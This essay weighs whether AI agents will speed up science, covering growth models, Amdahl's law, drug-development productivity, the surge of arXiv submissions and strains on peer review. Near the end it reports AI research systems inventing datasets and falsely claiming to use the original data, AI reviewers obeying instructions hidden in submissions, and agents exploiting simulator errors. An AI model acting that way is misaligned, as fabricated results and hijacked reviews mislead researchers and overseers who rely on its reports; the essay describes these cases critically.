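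From this he concludes that AI could multiply the rate of such discoveries by ten or more, giving what he calls the "compressed 21st century". He does not expect much more than that, because biological experiments are slow. He thinks they will limit AI heavily at first, until it finds ways around some of the delays. His forecast also assumes models more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. OpenAI's work with agents on mouse genes doesn't show whether such models can make a discovery like CRISPR. But the 25-year delay does support part of his case, since every biologist had access to the fact and almost none saw its use.

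In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought uses the same kind of formula to calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold, or close to doubling every year. With research effort growing at a steady rate, the inputs in the worked example above give a factor of nearly 400, so Forethought's figure looks about right. The tenfold jump in the table would raise knowledge by only about 65% in ten years, compared with about 170% from a century of growth at 1% a year.

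Forethought thinks AI can supply the 600-fold rise because AI research effort grows much faster than the number of human researchers. In 2025 the group estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together these allow the number of AI agents to grow 25-fold each year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4%. Even this growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does a small share of the work. The group considers it likely that AI effort will match human effort within two decades, and after that AI would make up most of the total.

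Forethought's conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after that point. To allow for slow experiments and limited equipment, Forethought raises the growth in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and still concludes that such progress is more likely than not. The extra factor of ten is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. Forethought also averages progress over all fields, so a century's worth could come mostly from mathematics and computer science while medicine barely advanced, which would be remarkable but different from the decade Amodei describes.

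### Do more agents mean more researchers?

In all of these arguments, S has to include agents as well as people. Forethought defines AI research effort as the number of human researchers needed to make an equal contribution. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how many agents equal one researcher, or whether the thousandth agent adds as much as the first.

A laboratory can add AI agents without lowering their average ability, because every copy of a model is as able as the first. Universities had to recruit people less suited to research as they expanded, if Ekerdt and Wu are right. A laboratory can also switch all its agents to a better model on the day it appears. Charles Jones explains that more years of schooling make human researchers better, but schooling can't be lengthened forever, so the gain happens only once. Models have improved every year, and if that continues,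 the quality of agents can keep rising along with their number.

As with repeated searches for software flaws, copies of an agent resemble one another, so λ may be lower for agents than for the people in the historical figures. If λ is 0.5 for agents and β stays at 3, ten times as many agents would multiply the growth rate of knowledge by about 3.2 at first, but would raise the level of knowledge by less than half in the long run. A laboratory would need 100 times as many agents to match ten times as many researchers whose work did not overlap. Duplication of this kind only makes progress more expensive, and the extra expense may be affordable because agents are cheap.

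A shared blind spot, such as a hypothesis that the model never proposes, is worse because more copies don't help at all. Human researchers have blind spots too, as the history of CRISPR suggests, but they differ in training, equipment and stubbornness, and one unusual person may be enough to find what the others missed. Laboratories could reduce the problem by combining models from different companies or by giving agents different literatures to start from. The argument depends a good deal on how much such mixtures help, and the growth formula can't be used to estimate this because economists fitted it to data on people.

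Duplication matters less when agents work on different problems. OpenAI's mathematical model had about 4,000 problems to work on, so its agents didn't need to have different ideas from one another. On a single hard question, such as what causes a disease, copies of an agent are more likely to pursue the same few ideas. Smith's point about working in parallel is therefore strongest for fields with long lists of well-defined questions.

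Agents may take over only some parts of research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a tool for searching through many combinations, and find that its value varies by field and by stage of research. It helps more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where puzzling results are rare. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a strong aid to design, while the gains from tools for choosing questions are less obvious.

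Charles Jones has a version of the formula in which machines take over a share of research tasks, and the economy builds more machines as it grows. If population grows by 1% a year and β is 3, long-run growth is 0.33% a year with no automation. Automating half of the tasks raises it to 0.40%, and automating all of them raises it to 0.50%. These rises are lasting but small. If β is low, the same model gives far larger effects, and growth can even become self-reinforcing. The model treats a machine as ordinary equipment, like a lathe, and leaves out the rapid fall in AI running costs that Forethought relies on.

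Charles Jones also points out that scientists have been automating research for at least a century, with microscopes, computers, DNA sequencing machines and the internet, yet American growth has not risen. Perhaps growth would have fallen without these tools, and agents might likewise spend years making up for slowing growth in the number of human researchers. Forethought would answer that most new technologies multiply a researcher's productivity only once, while agents can become more numerous and more capable every year. Earlier tools still needed scientists to use them, and the number of scientists has grown by only a few per cent a year.

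## The objection that the slowest step sets the pace

The growth formula treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the awkward implication that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But real research has different steps, and adding researchers at one step may not speed up the next. A biologist with a thousand agents could generate a thousand hypotheses in a morning and still have to wait three weeks for the cells to grow.

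### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Part of any program has to run in sequence, and extra processors do nothing for that part. Applied to agents, his law is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

where f is the share of the work that agents speed up, measured by the time it used to take, and k is how many times faster they make it.

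Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, programming and analysis and 10 on waiting for an experiment, so f is 0.9. If agents work ten times as fast, the 90 days shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3. If agents do their part instantly, the 10 days of waiting remain and the speed-up is 10. If the experiment takes up half of the original project time, agents can at most double the pace.

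| Share of the work that agents speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law describes a single project whose steps happen in sequence. While one experiment runs, a scientist can use agents to prepare the next, so a laboratory may finish more projects a year without finishing any of them sooner. This only helps if the laboratory has a spare bench, instrument or group of patients for the extra projects.

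### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to the people who direct agents. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. For most of them the agent can guess what the person wants. For the rest, a share called ν (nu), it can't, and the person has to supply the answer. People also check the output, correct mistakes and divide the job into pieces, and Liang assumes that each of these costs grows with the length of the task. Human effort H is then

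H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where the three c's are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A task twice as long needs twice the human effort. Better agents reduce the c's, but they don't remove ν, because a test that exposes a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are novel, and each takes the person one unit of effort to specify. An ordinary agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision. A more accurate agent that catches most of its own mistakes needs 0.36, and no further improvement of that kind could reduce this below 0.30, the effort needed to specify the novel decisions.

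Some decisions become apparent only during the work. Liang imagines someone telling an agent to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction seems complete until the agent proposes something legally doubtful, or a business that would collapse after six months. Longer projects reveal more of these unstated preferences. But Liang accepts that human effort need not grow at all for a search with a fully stated goal and an automatic check. OpenAI's mathematical results, most of which needed a single prompt, seem to be searches of this kind.

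Liang calls the proportionality between human effort and task length "essentially bookkeeping" because it follows from the model's assumptions, and the simulations illustrate the model without testing it. Effort can also be very small while remaining proportional to length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and a person who wants an 80% chance of success between checks must check every 22 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the person must check only every 223 steps, so effort still grows with the length of the task, but at about a tenth of the rate. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a task, because the share of the work that is novel would then fall as the task went on. In March 2026 Liang knew of no system that learned this way.

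Liang also uses Amdahl's law to interpret Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in about a decade. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the last, then speeding up the routine part can raise the pace at most tenfold. That limit matches the forecast, but the match depends on the assumed 90%, and 95% would give a limit of twentyfold. Amodei himself attributed the limit to slow experiments, and the largely independent discoveries he describes don't fit a single chain. Liang grants that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could work through the chain in days, so the tenfold limit applies only while insights arrive at human speed.

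### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and leaked, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for them. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production partly on this example, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the theory to explain Charles Jones's view of AI. The theory would explain why earlier automation did not raise American growth, even though the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

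Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 tasks can't replace each other at all, as with left and right shoes. As long as σ is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks still give limited output. If the tasks that become free and unlimited account for a share s of spending, and the amount of every other task stays the same, output rises by a factor of

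(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If thinking work accounts for a third of the economy, making all of it free would raise output by about 19% at the same σ. With σ at 0.75, making all of it free would more than triple output.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a similar model of a single laboratory or field with a fixed budget. If the tasks can't replace one another, his formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If they partly can, the laboratory does more of the cheap tasks and fewer of the expensive ones, for example by simulating more and measuring less, and the ceiling rises. The two models together give the following gains when agents do 90% of the work at no cost.

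| Substitution between tasks | Other work stays as it was | Freed people and money move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | 1 | 10 |
| Slight (σ = 0.3) | 2.7 | 27 |
| Moderate (σ = 0.5) | 10 | 100 |

Amdahl's tenfold gain therefore assumes that the time saved goes into the slow step. One scientist who does every step in turn can easily shift time this way. A drug company's chemists can't use the time they save to supply patients for a trial, so the company's gain may be closer to the middle column.

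### Eroom's law

Drug development offers a historical test, because some of its steps became cheaper by orders of magnitude long before agents existed. Between 1950 and 2010, researchers gained DNA sequencing, computer-aided drug design and machines that screen huge numbers of compounds. Over the same period, the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every nine years. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

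The record fits the idea that the cheaper steps were never the ones holding back drug development. But Amdahl's law can't explain the whole hundredfold decline. The law can account for a lack of improvement, but speeding up one step never slows a project down, so something else must have become harder.

Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* gives most weight to the success of older drugs. A drug works as well after its patent expires, but copies often sell for about a tenth of the price of a new branded drug. These copies now fill over 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A new drug has to beat them, so companies have moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where tests on cells and animals poorly predict what will happen in patients. Researchers have also given up some productive methods for good reasons, including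 experiments that doctors ran on patients in the 1950s and 1960s and that would now cause horror.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on clinical trials, where recruiting patients, paying staff and monitoring results have all become more expensive. A shortage of ideas is a less likely cause. Scannell notes that many biological targets remain untried and that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite.

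Agents would help more under some of these explanations than others. If old drugs have raised the standard that new ones must meet, the fall in output per dollar partly reflects past success, and drugs found with any new research tool would have to meet the same standard. If poor laboratory tests are to blame, a tool that predicted results in patients would be extremely valuable. Scannell argues that accurate prediction usually matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. In that case, agents that only propose more molecules would help no more than screening machines did.

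The decline stopped around 2010, and a modest recovery followed. Annual approvals had stayed between 20 and 30 for years and then roughly doubled. Charles River Laboratories, a contract research company, lists 20 in 2005 and 46 in 2025. Scannell attributes part of the recovery to genetics, which lets researchers match a rare disease to its cause and test drugs on realistic models of it. The new drugs also tend to have fewer eligible patients each, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery.

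According to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The return on research spending was 7.0% in 2025, but only 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development worldwide rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. Drug candidates roughly quadrupled while American approvals a little more than doubled. The two counts cover different places and slightly different years, but nothing in them suggests that more candidates bring a proportional increase in medicines.

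### If the slow share shrinks

Amdahl's law treats the share of work that agents can speed up as fixed, but agents may learn to do more of the steps. If the share they can't speed up falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum overall speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times. Jones and Tonetti's own historical estimates support this reply. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. They got the task figures by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they describe as heroic, and halving the estimated pace of automation weakens several of their results.

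The same model still predicts slow acceleration. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and becomes explosive before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it predicts much earlier automation than Jones does.

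The reply works only if the slow share of tasks keeps shrinking in the field under discussion. Automating 95% of tasks perfectly and then stopping would raise output only 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, agents must also come to run on less computing, because a fixed supply spread over more tasks leaves less for each.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents will also speed up choosing and checking, because both involve reasoning. He agrees, except where a decision needs something reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf. Mathematics needs few measurements, so the share of its work that stays slow could become very small. In medicine, that share can fall only if somebody also finds faster ways to make the measurements.

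### Fewer experiments, better chosen

Agents could also speed up science by making some experiments unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one drug in ten succeeds in trials, so a company has to test ten on average for each success. If better predictions raise the success rate to one in two, it needs to test only two, and successes per trial rise fivefold even though no trial runs faster.

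Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect methods that rank ideas before costly tests to be very valuable, and they recommend simulations as filters. They also explain why filters can't replace experiments. Simulations are often crude approximations, and agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's mistakes. Medical records show which treatments and outcomes go together without establishing that one causes the other. Better predictions could also make trials harder to fill, because treatments tailored to small groups divide a limited supply of volunteers.

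Scannell is doubtful for another reason. Prediction programs learn from data, and the data are bad for diseases that still lack good drugs. Laboratory models that fail to pick out useful drugs are unlikely to produce reliable examples for training an AI. DeBardeleben worries that a whole research programme could go wrong because its projects all look plausible but rest on the same mistaken assumption. He suggests reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could disprove such an assumption.

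Supporters of this reply therefore need to show that each confirmed result takes fewer experiments, or that a larger share of trials succeed, without a shift towards easier questions. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes an early benefit in drug programmes that used AI. Across the industry, success rates held steady in 2025 and development times lengthened.

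### Reorganising around cheap thinking

Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they got the full benefit, because they first had to rebuild their factories around the motors. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites the economic historian Paul David on this delay and notes that the transition was not complete until the 1940s. A laboratory might likewise stop rationing ideas and spend the money it saves on instruments, technicians and trial sites. This would move it from the middle column of the earlier table to the right-hand one.

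DeBardeleben describes closed-loop laboratories, in which agents propose an experiment, run the instruments within set limits and use the result to choose the next measurement. These laboratories work best when they can standardise samples and procedures. They help less with research that depends on rare observations, fieldwork or huge shared facilities, and Tomašev and colleagues note that a particle accelerator takes years to build.

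Liang's model of teams gives another reason for caution, which is that each person's agents produce work that everyone else has to absorb. In one example, agents that make each person ten times as productive reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18 but shorten the project by only 45%. Liang invented the coordination costs, but anyone who has merged several people's code will recognise the problem. Agrawal and colleagues also find that gains depend on how many scientists are expert with AI and on how institutions organise their work.

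Even a successful reorganisation might bring only a one-time rise in productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, whose effect on productivity growth faded once most people had it. Laboratories can show that a reorganisation has worked only by completing whole projects faster or more cheaply. For growth to last, the gains would have to continue after most laboratories have reorganised.

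### The quantity in dispute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how much the slowest steps limit overall progress. That depends on the share of time and money spent on steps agents don't speed up, and on how easily other work can replace those steps. Economists such as Jones and Tonetti expect the share to fall slowly and substitution to be weak, while optimists expect the share to fall quickly. Each time the share halves, the ceiling on the overall speedup doubles.

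Benjamin Jones suggests a way to measure part of this from laboratory accounts. In his model, the short-run gain from slightly better machines is proportional to their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines, including AI, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 2%. The share falls when machines only get better at tasks they already do, and rises when they take over new ones. A rising share could also mean that a laboratory has bought more AI than it needs, so the accounts aren't enough without a second measure, such as the time from posing a question to confirming the answer.

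## The objection that more papers are not more knowledge

Amdahl's law measures how fast projects finish, on the assumption that finishing more of them is a gain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this assumption for science. In *Could AI slow science?*, posted in July 2025 on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they point out that the yearly number of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed on every measure they could find. They call this the production-progress paradox and expect AI to make it worse.

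### Papers and breakthroughs

Progress has no agreed unit, so Narayanan and Kapoor collect several rough measures. One research team counts a paper as disruptive if people who cite it stop citing the older work behind it. The number of disruptive papers has stayed roughly constant, while their share of all papers has shrunk. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Matt Clancy found that about 90% of the discoveries honoured in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

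All of these measures have problems. Citation habits change over time, and the disruption score misses AlphaFold, which won its makers a Nobel Prize. Prizes may be going to older work only because committees take longer to recognise a breakthrough. Collison and Nielsen's survey suggests steady progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think progress has clearly fallen relative to the number of papers, researchers and dollars, but are less sure that total progress has. Steady progress from 500 times as many papers is a poor return, but AI would slow science only if the extra papers did some harm.

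### How extra papers could do harm

The usual explanation for the poor return is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains slowdowns within a field at best, because new tools keep opening fields, such as molecular biology, where easy discoveries are plentiful again.

They give more weight to limited attention, since a scientist can read only so many papers a year. As a field publishes more, its members fall back on the papers everyone already knows, and an unfamiliar idea is less likely to reach enough readers to catch on. This makes ambitious work riskier for its author. Universities add to the problem by judging people on what they can count, mainly papers and grants. The Nobel-winning physicist Peter Higgs said that a modern university would not have thought him productive enough to hire. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth writes in Persuasion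 that only about 10% of grant applications succeed, so researchers always need another paper on the way and choose safe projects that will yield one.

If this account is right, AI does harm just by making papers easier to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

They also expect more mistakes. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a letter to two US senators' offices, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) report flaws in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A typical mistake was to test a model on data also used to train it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Peer reviewers rarely read the code behind a paper, and often they have no access to it. Authors promised to share data and code in 1,800 biomedical papers, but did not do so for 93% of them.

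Their last worry is that a model that predicts accurately could keep a wrong theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe still predicted the planets' movements well, because they added small circles to the orbits whenever a prediction failed. More recently, one group trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

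A reader commenting on the forum copy of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that they discuss the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts they respond to concern much more capable systems. The objection is fair about coding mistakes, since better agents should make fewer of them. But the argument about attention would apply even if every paper were correct.

### What two large studies found

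Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. In an earlier version of the study, quoted in Kapoor and Narayanan's letter, AI users published only 67% more papers, so the size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on method.

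Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measuring how wide a region random batches of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. This figure compares two groups of papers, and the AI group made up only 0.75% of the total, though Requarth describes it as the range of science shrinking by nearly 5%. Science as a whole narrows only if researchers abandon other topics to write papers that use AI. That may well be happening, because Hao and colleagues found that AI use clusters in topics with plenty of data.

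Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They describe "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. However, the papers that follow from an AI paper cover a region 3.46% wider on average.

Most of this evidence is about tools quite unlike agents. The most common methods in the data include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in large datasets. Hao and colleagues call their results for the period since 2023 preliminary and do not claim that AI caused the differences. An agent working on a proof needs no large dataset, so agents may draw researchers towards different topics, perhaps those where answers are easy to check.

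In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from three servers. They dated each author's adoption of language models to the first paper whose abstract resembled a model's wording. After that, adopters posted more papers than similar authors who had not adopted. The increase was 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science, 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% on the social science server SSRN.

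Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose an author averages two papers a month, with some random variation, and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers than usual, averaging 1.4. When the author returns to the usual two, output seems to have risen by 43%.

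Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis on real data and got an apparent rise of about 43%. They got about 35% when they flagged papers at random, and about 45% when they flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find". The method produced a rise of about 12% even in the years before ChatGPT. They accept that language models may raise output, but the figures of 36 to 60% are no longer good evidence of this.

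The study's finding about prose is harder to dismiss. Among papers written without a language model, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among papers written with one, they were less likely to. Expert reviews of 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors and reviewers had long used good writing as a rough sign of careful work, and they can no longer rely on it.

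Kusumegi and colleagues also found evidence that AI search can lead readers to less familiar work. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often than people who came through Google, and they opened newer and less-cited papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to concentrate attention on famous papers, as they think Google Scholar does. Renault and colleagues' criticism does not apply to this comparison, because it doesn't depend on knowing when each author started using AI. But the data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and long before agents could carry out a whole study.

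### Papers since agents arrived

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted monthly arXiv submissions to avoid having to detect AI text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, which was the usual rate. Chatbots therefore had no visible effect on the number of papers in those fields, which suggests that they did not greatly raise each author's output or that few authors used them. Submissions were 17% above trend from December 2025 to September 2026, soon after companies released models that could work alone for long periods.

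Submissions increased most in fields where research can be done entirely at a desk. The table compares submissions from January to September with those from the same months a year earlier, excluding papers also listed under computer science.

| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4.3% | 21.6% |
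| Experimental particle physics | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% |

In mathematics, monthly submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, which is harder to stop than a few people flooding the server. Papers with a single author rose from 1,142 to 3,049. The pattern fits the use of agents well, though Contaldi could not show which papers used them or judge the papers' quality. Contaldi's own paper took an agent about 3 hours and 45 minutes, with about 60 interactions, and would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

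*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the figure for September 2024. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. From October arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Contaldi expected the limit to have little effect, since most of the growth came from people who post one or two papers. By 23 October arXiv had received 31,672 submissions that month, more than in all of October 2025.

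Other restrictions came earlier. arXiv decided to require prior peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, according to The Decoder. Authors who submit AI text there without checking it now risk a one-year ban, TechSpot reports. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen 2026).

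### Who checks the papers

Each of these rules saves the time of people who judge papers, which may now be the scarcest resource in fields where agents do well. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe running agents that within weeks produced drafts they expected to need months to review. They also describe a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the time they save checking what it produced. Most of them presumably still save time overall, since someone who saves eight hours and spends three checking has gained five. But that counts only the author's own checking, and journals then ask other people to check the work again.

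Peer review was unreliable before AI. In controlled trials, researchers planted errors in manuscripts, and reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them. Training helped little. Three reviewers who each find 30% of errors would together find about two-thirds if their chances of finding each error were independent, which is probably optimistic. Two reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree. Journals in 2013 took nine to eighteen months on average to publish a paper. When other researchers repeated published experiments, they confirmed 36% of the results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

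More authors should also mean more reviewers. By Contaldi's figures, mathematics had 64% more authors and 108% more papers in September 2026 than a year before. If every author reviewed, each would have about 27% more reviewing to do. That sounds manageable if the newcomers can judge other people's mathematics, but some of them may be unable to judge their own.

Gusev and Bernal Neira see a deeper problem with authors, who are supposed to check their own work before it goes to peer review. They can't do that when their agents write more than they can read. A machine-written conference paper costs about two dollars by one estimate, while a careful review takes an expert several hours.

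AI conferences have been under strain the longest. Submissions in AI-related fields have risen tenfold since 2015, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's letter. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in late 2025.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could do much of the reviewing that people lack time for, and they are already good at some of it. In one test that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantial concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers. Human reviewers almost never rerun a calculation. When researchers deliberately broke the code behind a study, automated checkers with access to the program's logs caught nearly every failure, but they were worse at noticing when a paper described something its code did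 not do.

Copies of a reviewer catch far fewer errors than the same number of independent reviewers would. Suppose each reviewer misses 70% of errors. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both miss 49% of errors, and nine would all miss only 4%. In one study, nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that their votes were worth about two independent ones. Models trained on similar data tend to overlook the same things, as repeated searches for software flaws also show. Combining models from different companies helps, as do formal checks and human reviewers, but Gusev and Bernal Neira expect the overlap to shrink, not disappear.

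AI reviewers have also overrated writing by their own models and followed instructions that authors hid in submissions. People later found invented claims in papers that had passed automated review.

Human reviewers can be fooled too. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers for an AI conference, who didn't know who had written the papers, accepted three of four by an AI system called Carl, which had some human help. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested two other AI research systems on data to which his team had added random errors. One system reported 95% and sometimes 100% accuracy, which the added errors made impossible. Both sometimes invented a dataset, analysed it, and wrote that they had used the original. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper has little chance of noticing this. Shah wants journals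 to inspect the code and the record of what the agent did.

Nearly all of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a weakness measured in one model is little evidence about the next. Their argument applies well to missed bugs and invented data, but less clearly to shared mistakes, which can persist as each model improves if all the models learn from much the same text.

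### Solved problems and understanding

Some mathematicians object even to correct results. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies harm mathematics and its community by treating open problems as a benchmark. They asked mathematicians, the companies and society to deal with the problem urgently.

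William Thurston, a Fields medallist, described what such harm might look like. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his view that mathematicians find ways for people to understand mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. As a graduate student, he proved the main theorems in the theory of foliations, a branch of geometry, in papers that others found hard to read. Colleagues then advised students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". Few people stayed to answer the interesting questions that remained, and Thurston thought that neighbouring fields suffered too. Mathematicians earn credit for proving theorems, so newcomers have less reason to join a field without famous open problems. AI agents could leave many fields in that state at once.

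Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Tao expects the slow step in mathematics to move from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and persuading the community to accept them. Proof assistants help with verification, but someone still has to explain the argument so that others can use it elsewhere, and Tao thinks a computer-checked proof is still worth reading. Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent about a year on related fluid equations with the help of AI agents, wrote that the results were not the important thing. He wanted mathematicians to discuss how to train students, assign credit and decide what deserves a person's attention now that a mathematician and a model can do such work in a month.

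Understanding can also come after the proof. Within weeks of the Navier–Stokes announcement, researchers had written two papers that took the construction as given and worked out what it depends on. OpenAI has set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on how to assess and communicate its results. Gusev and Bernal Neira think the declaration has the wrong target, since anyone with access to the models can now try to solve a famous problem, whatever the companies do.

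Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call pure mathematics an extreme case, because its purpose is understanding. A weather forecast, by contrast, is useful even to people who don't know how it was made. Most sciences lie between the two, and in them the loss of understanding matters mainly because fewer people can correct old theories, train students or think of the next question.

### Is most science incremental anyway?

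Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that the whole objection judges agents by the wrong standard. They say most research consists of small, sound steps that extend earlier results, and breakthroughs rest on those steps. If agents can take the small steps, they can do most of what scientists do. As evidence, Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the long decline in the share of disruptive papers, the same finding Narayanan and Kapoor use to show that science has slowed.

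The finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case rather better. If breakthroughs depended on the number of small steps, the enormous increase in small steps should have brought many more breakthroughs, but their number has stayed about level. Small steps may still be necessary, and many have practical value. A slightly better method for running a power grid, for example, saves money even if it isn't a breakthrough.

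Gusev and Bernal Neira's proposal for checking is more persuasive. They would have experts check a random sample of the results that agents have approved, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change. If experts check 100 results out of 10,000 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 10,000 are wrong, with a hundredth of the work of checking them all. Up to 300 wrong results could remain, and nobody would know which ones. Factories accept that kind of risk when they test only a sample of their light bulbs, and a field could accept it for minor results as long as researchers look more closely at a result before building anything important on it.

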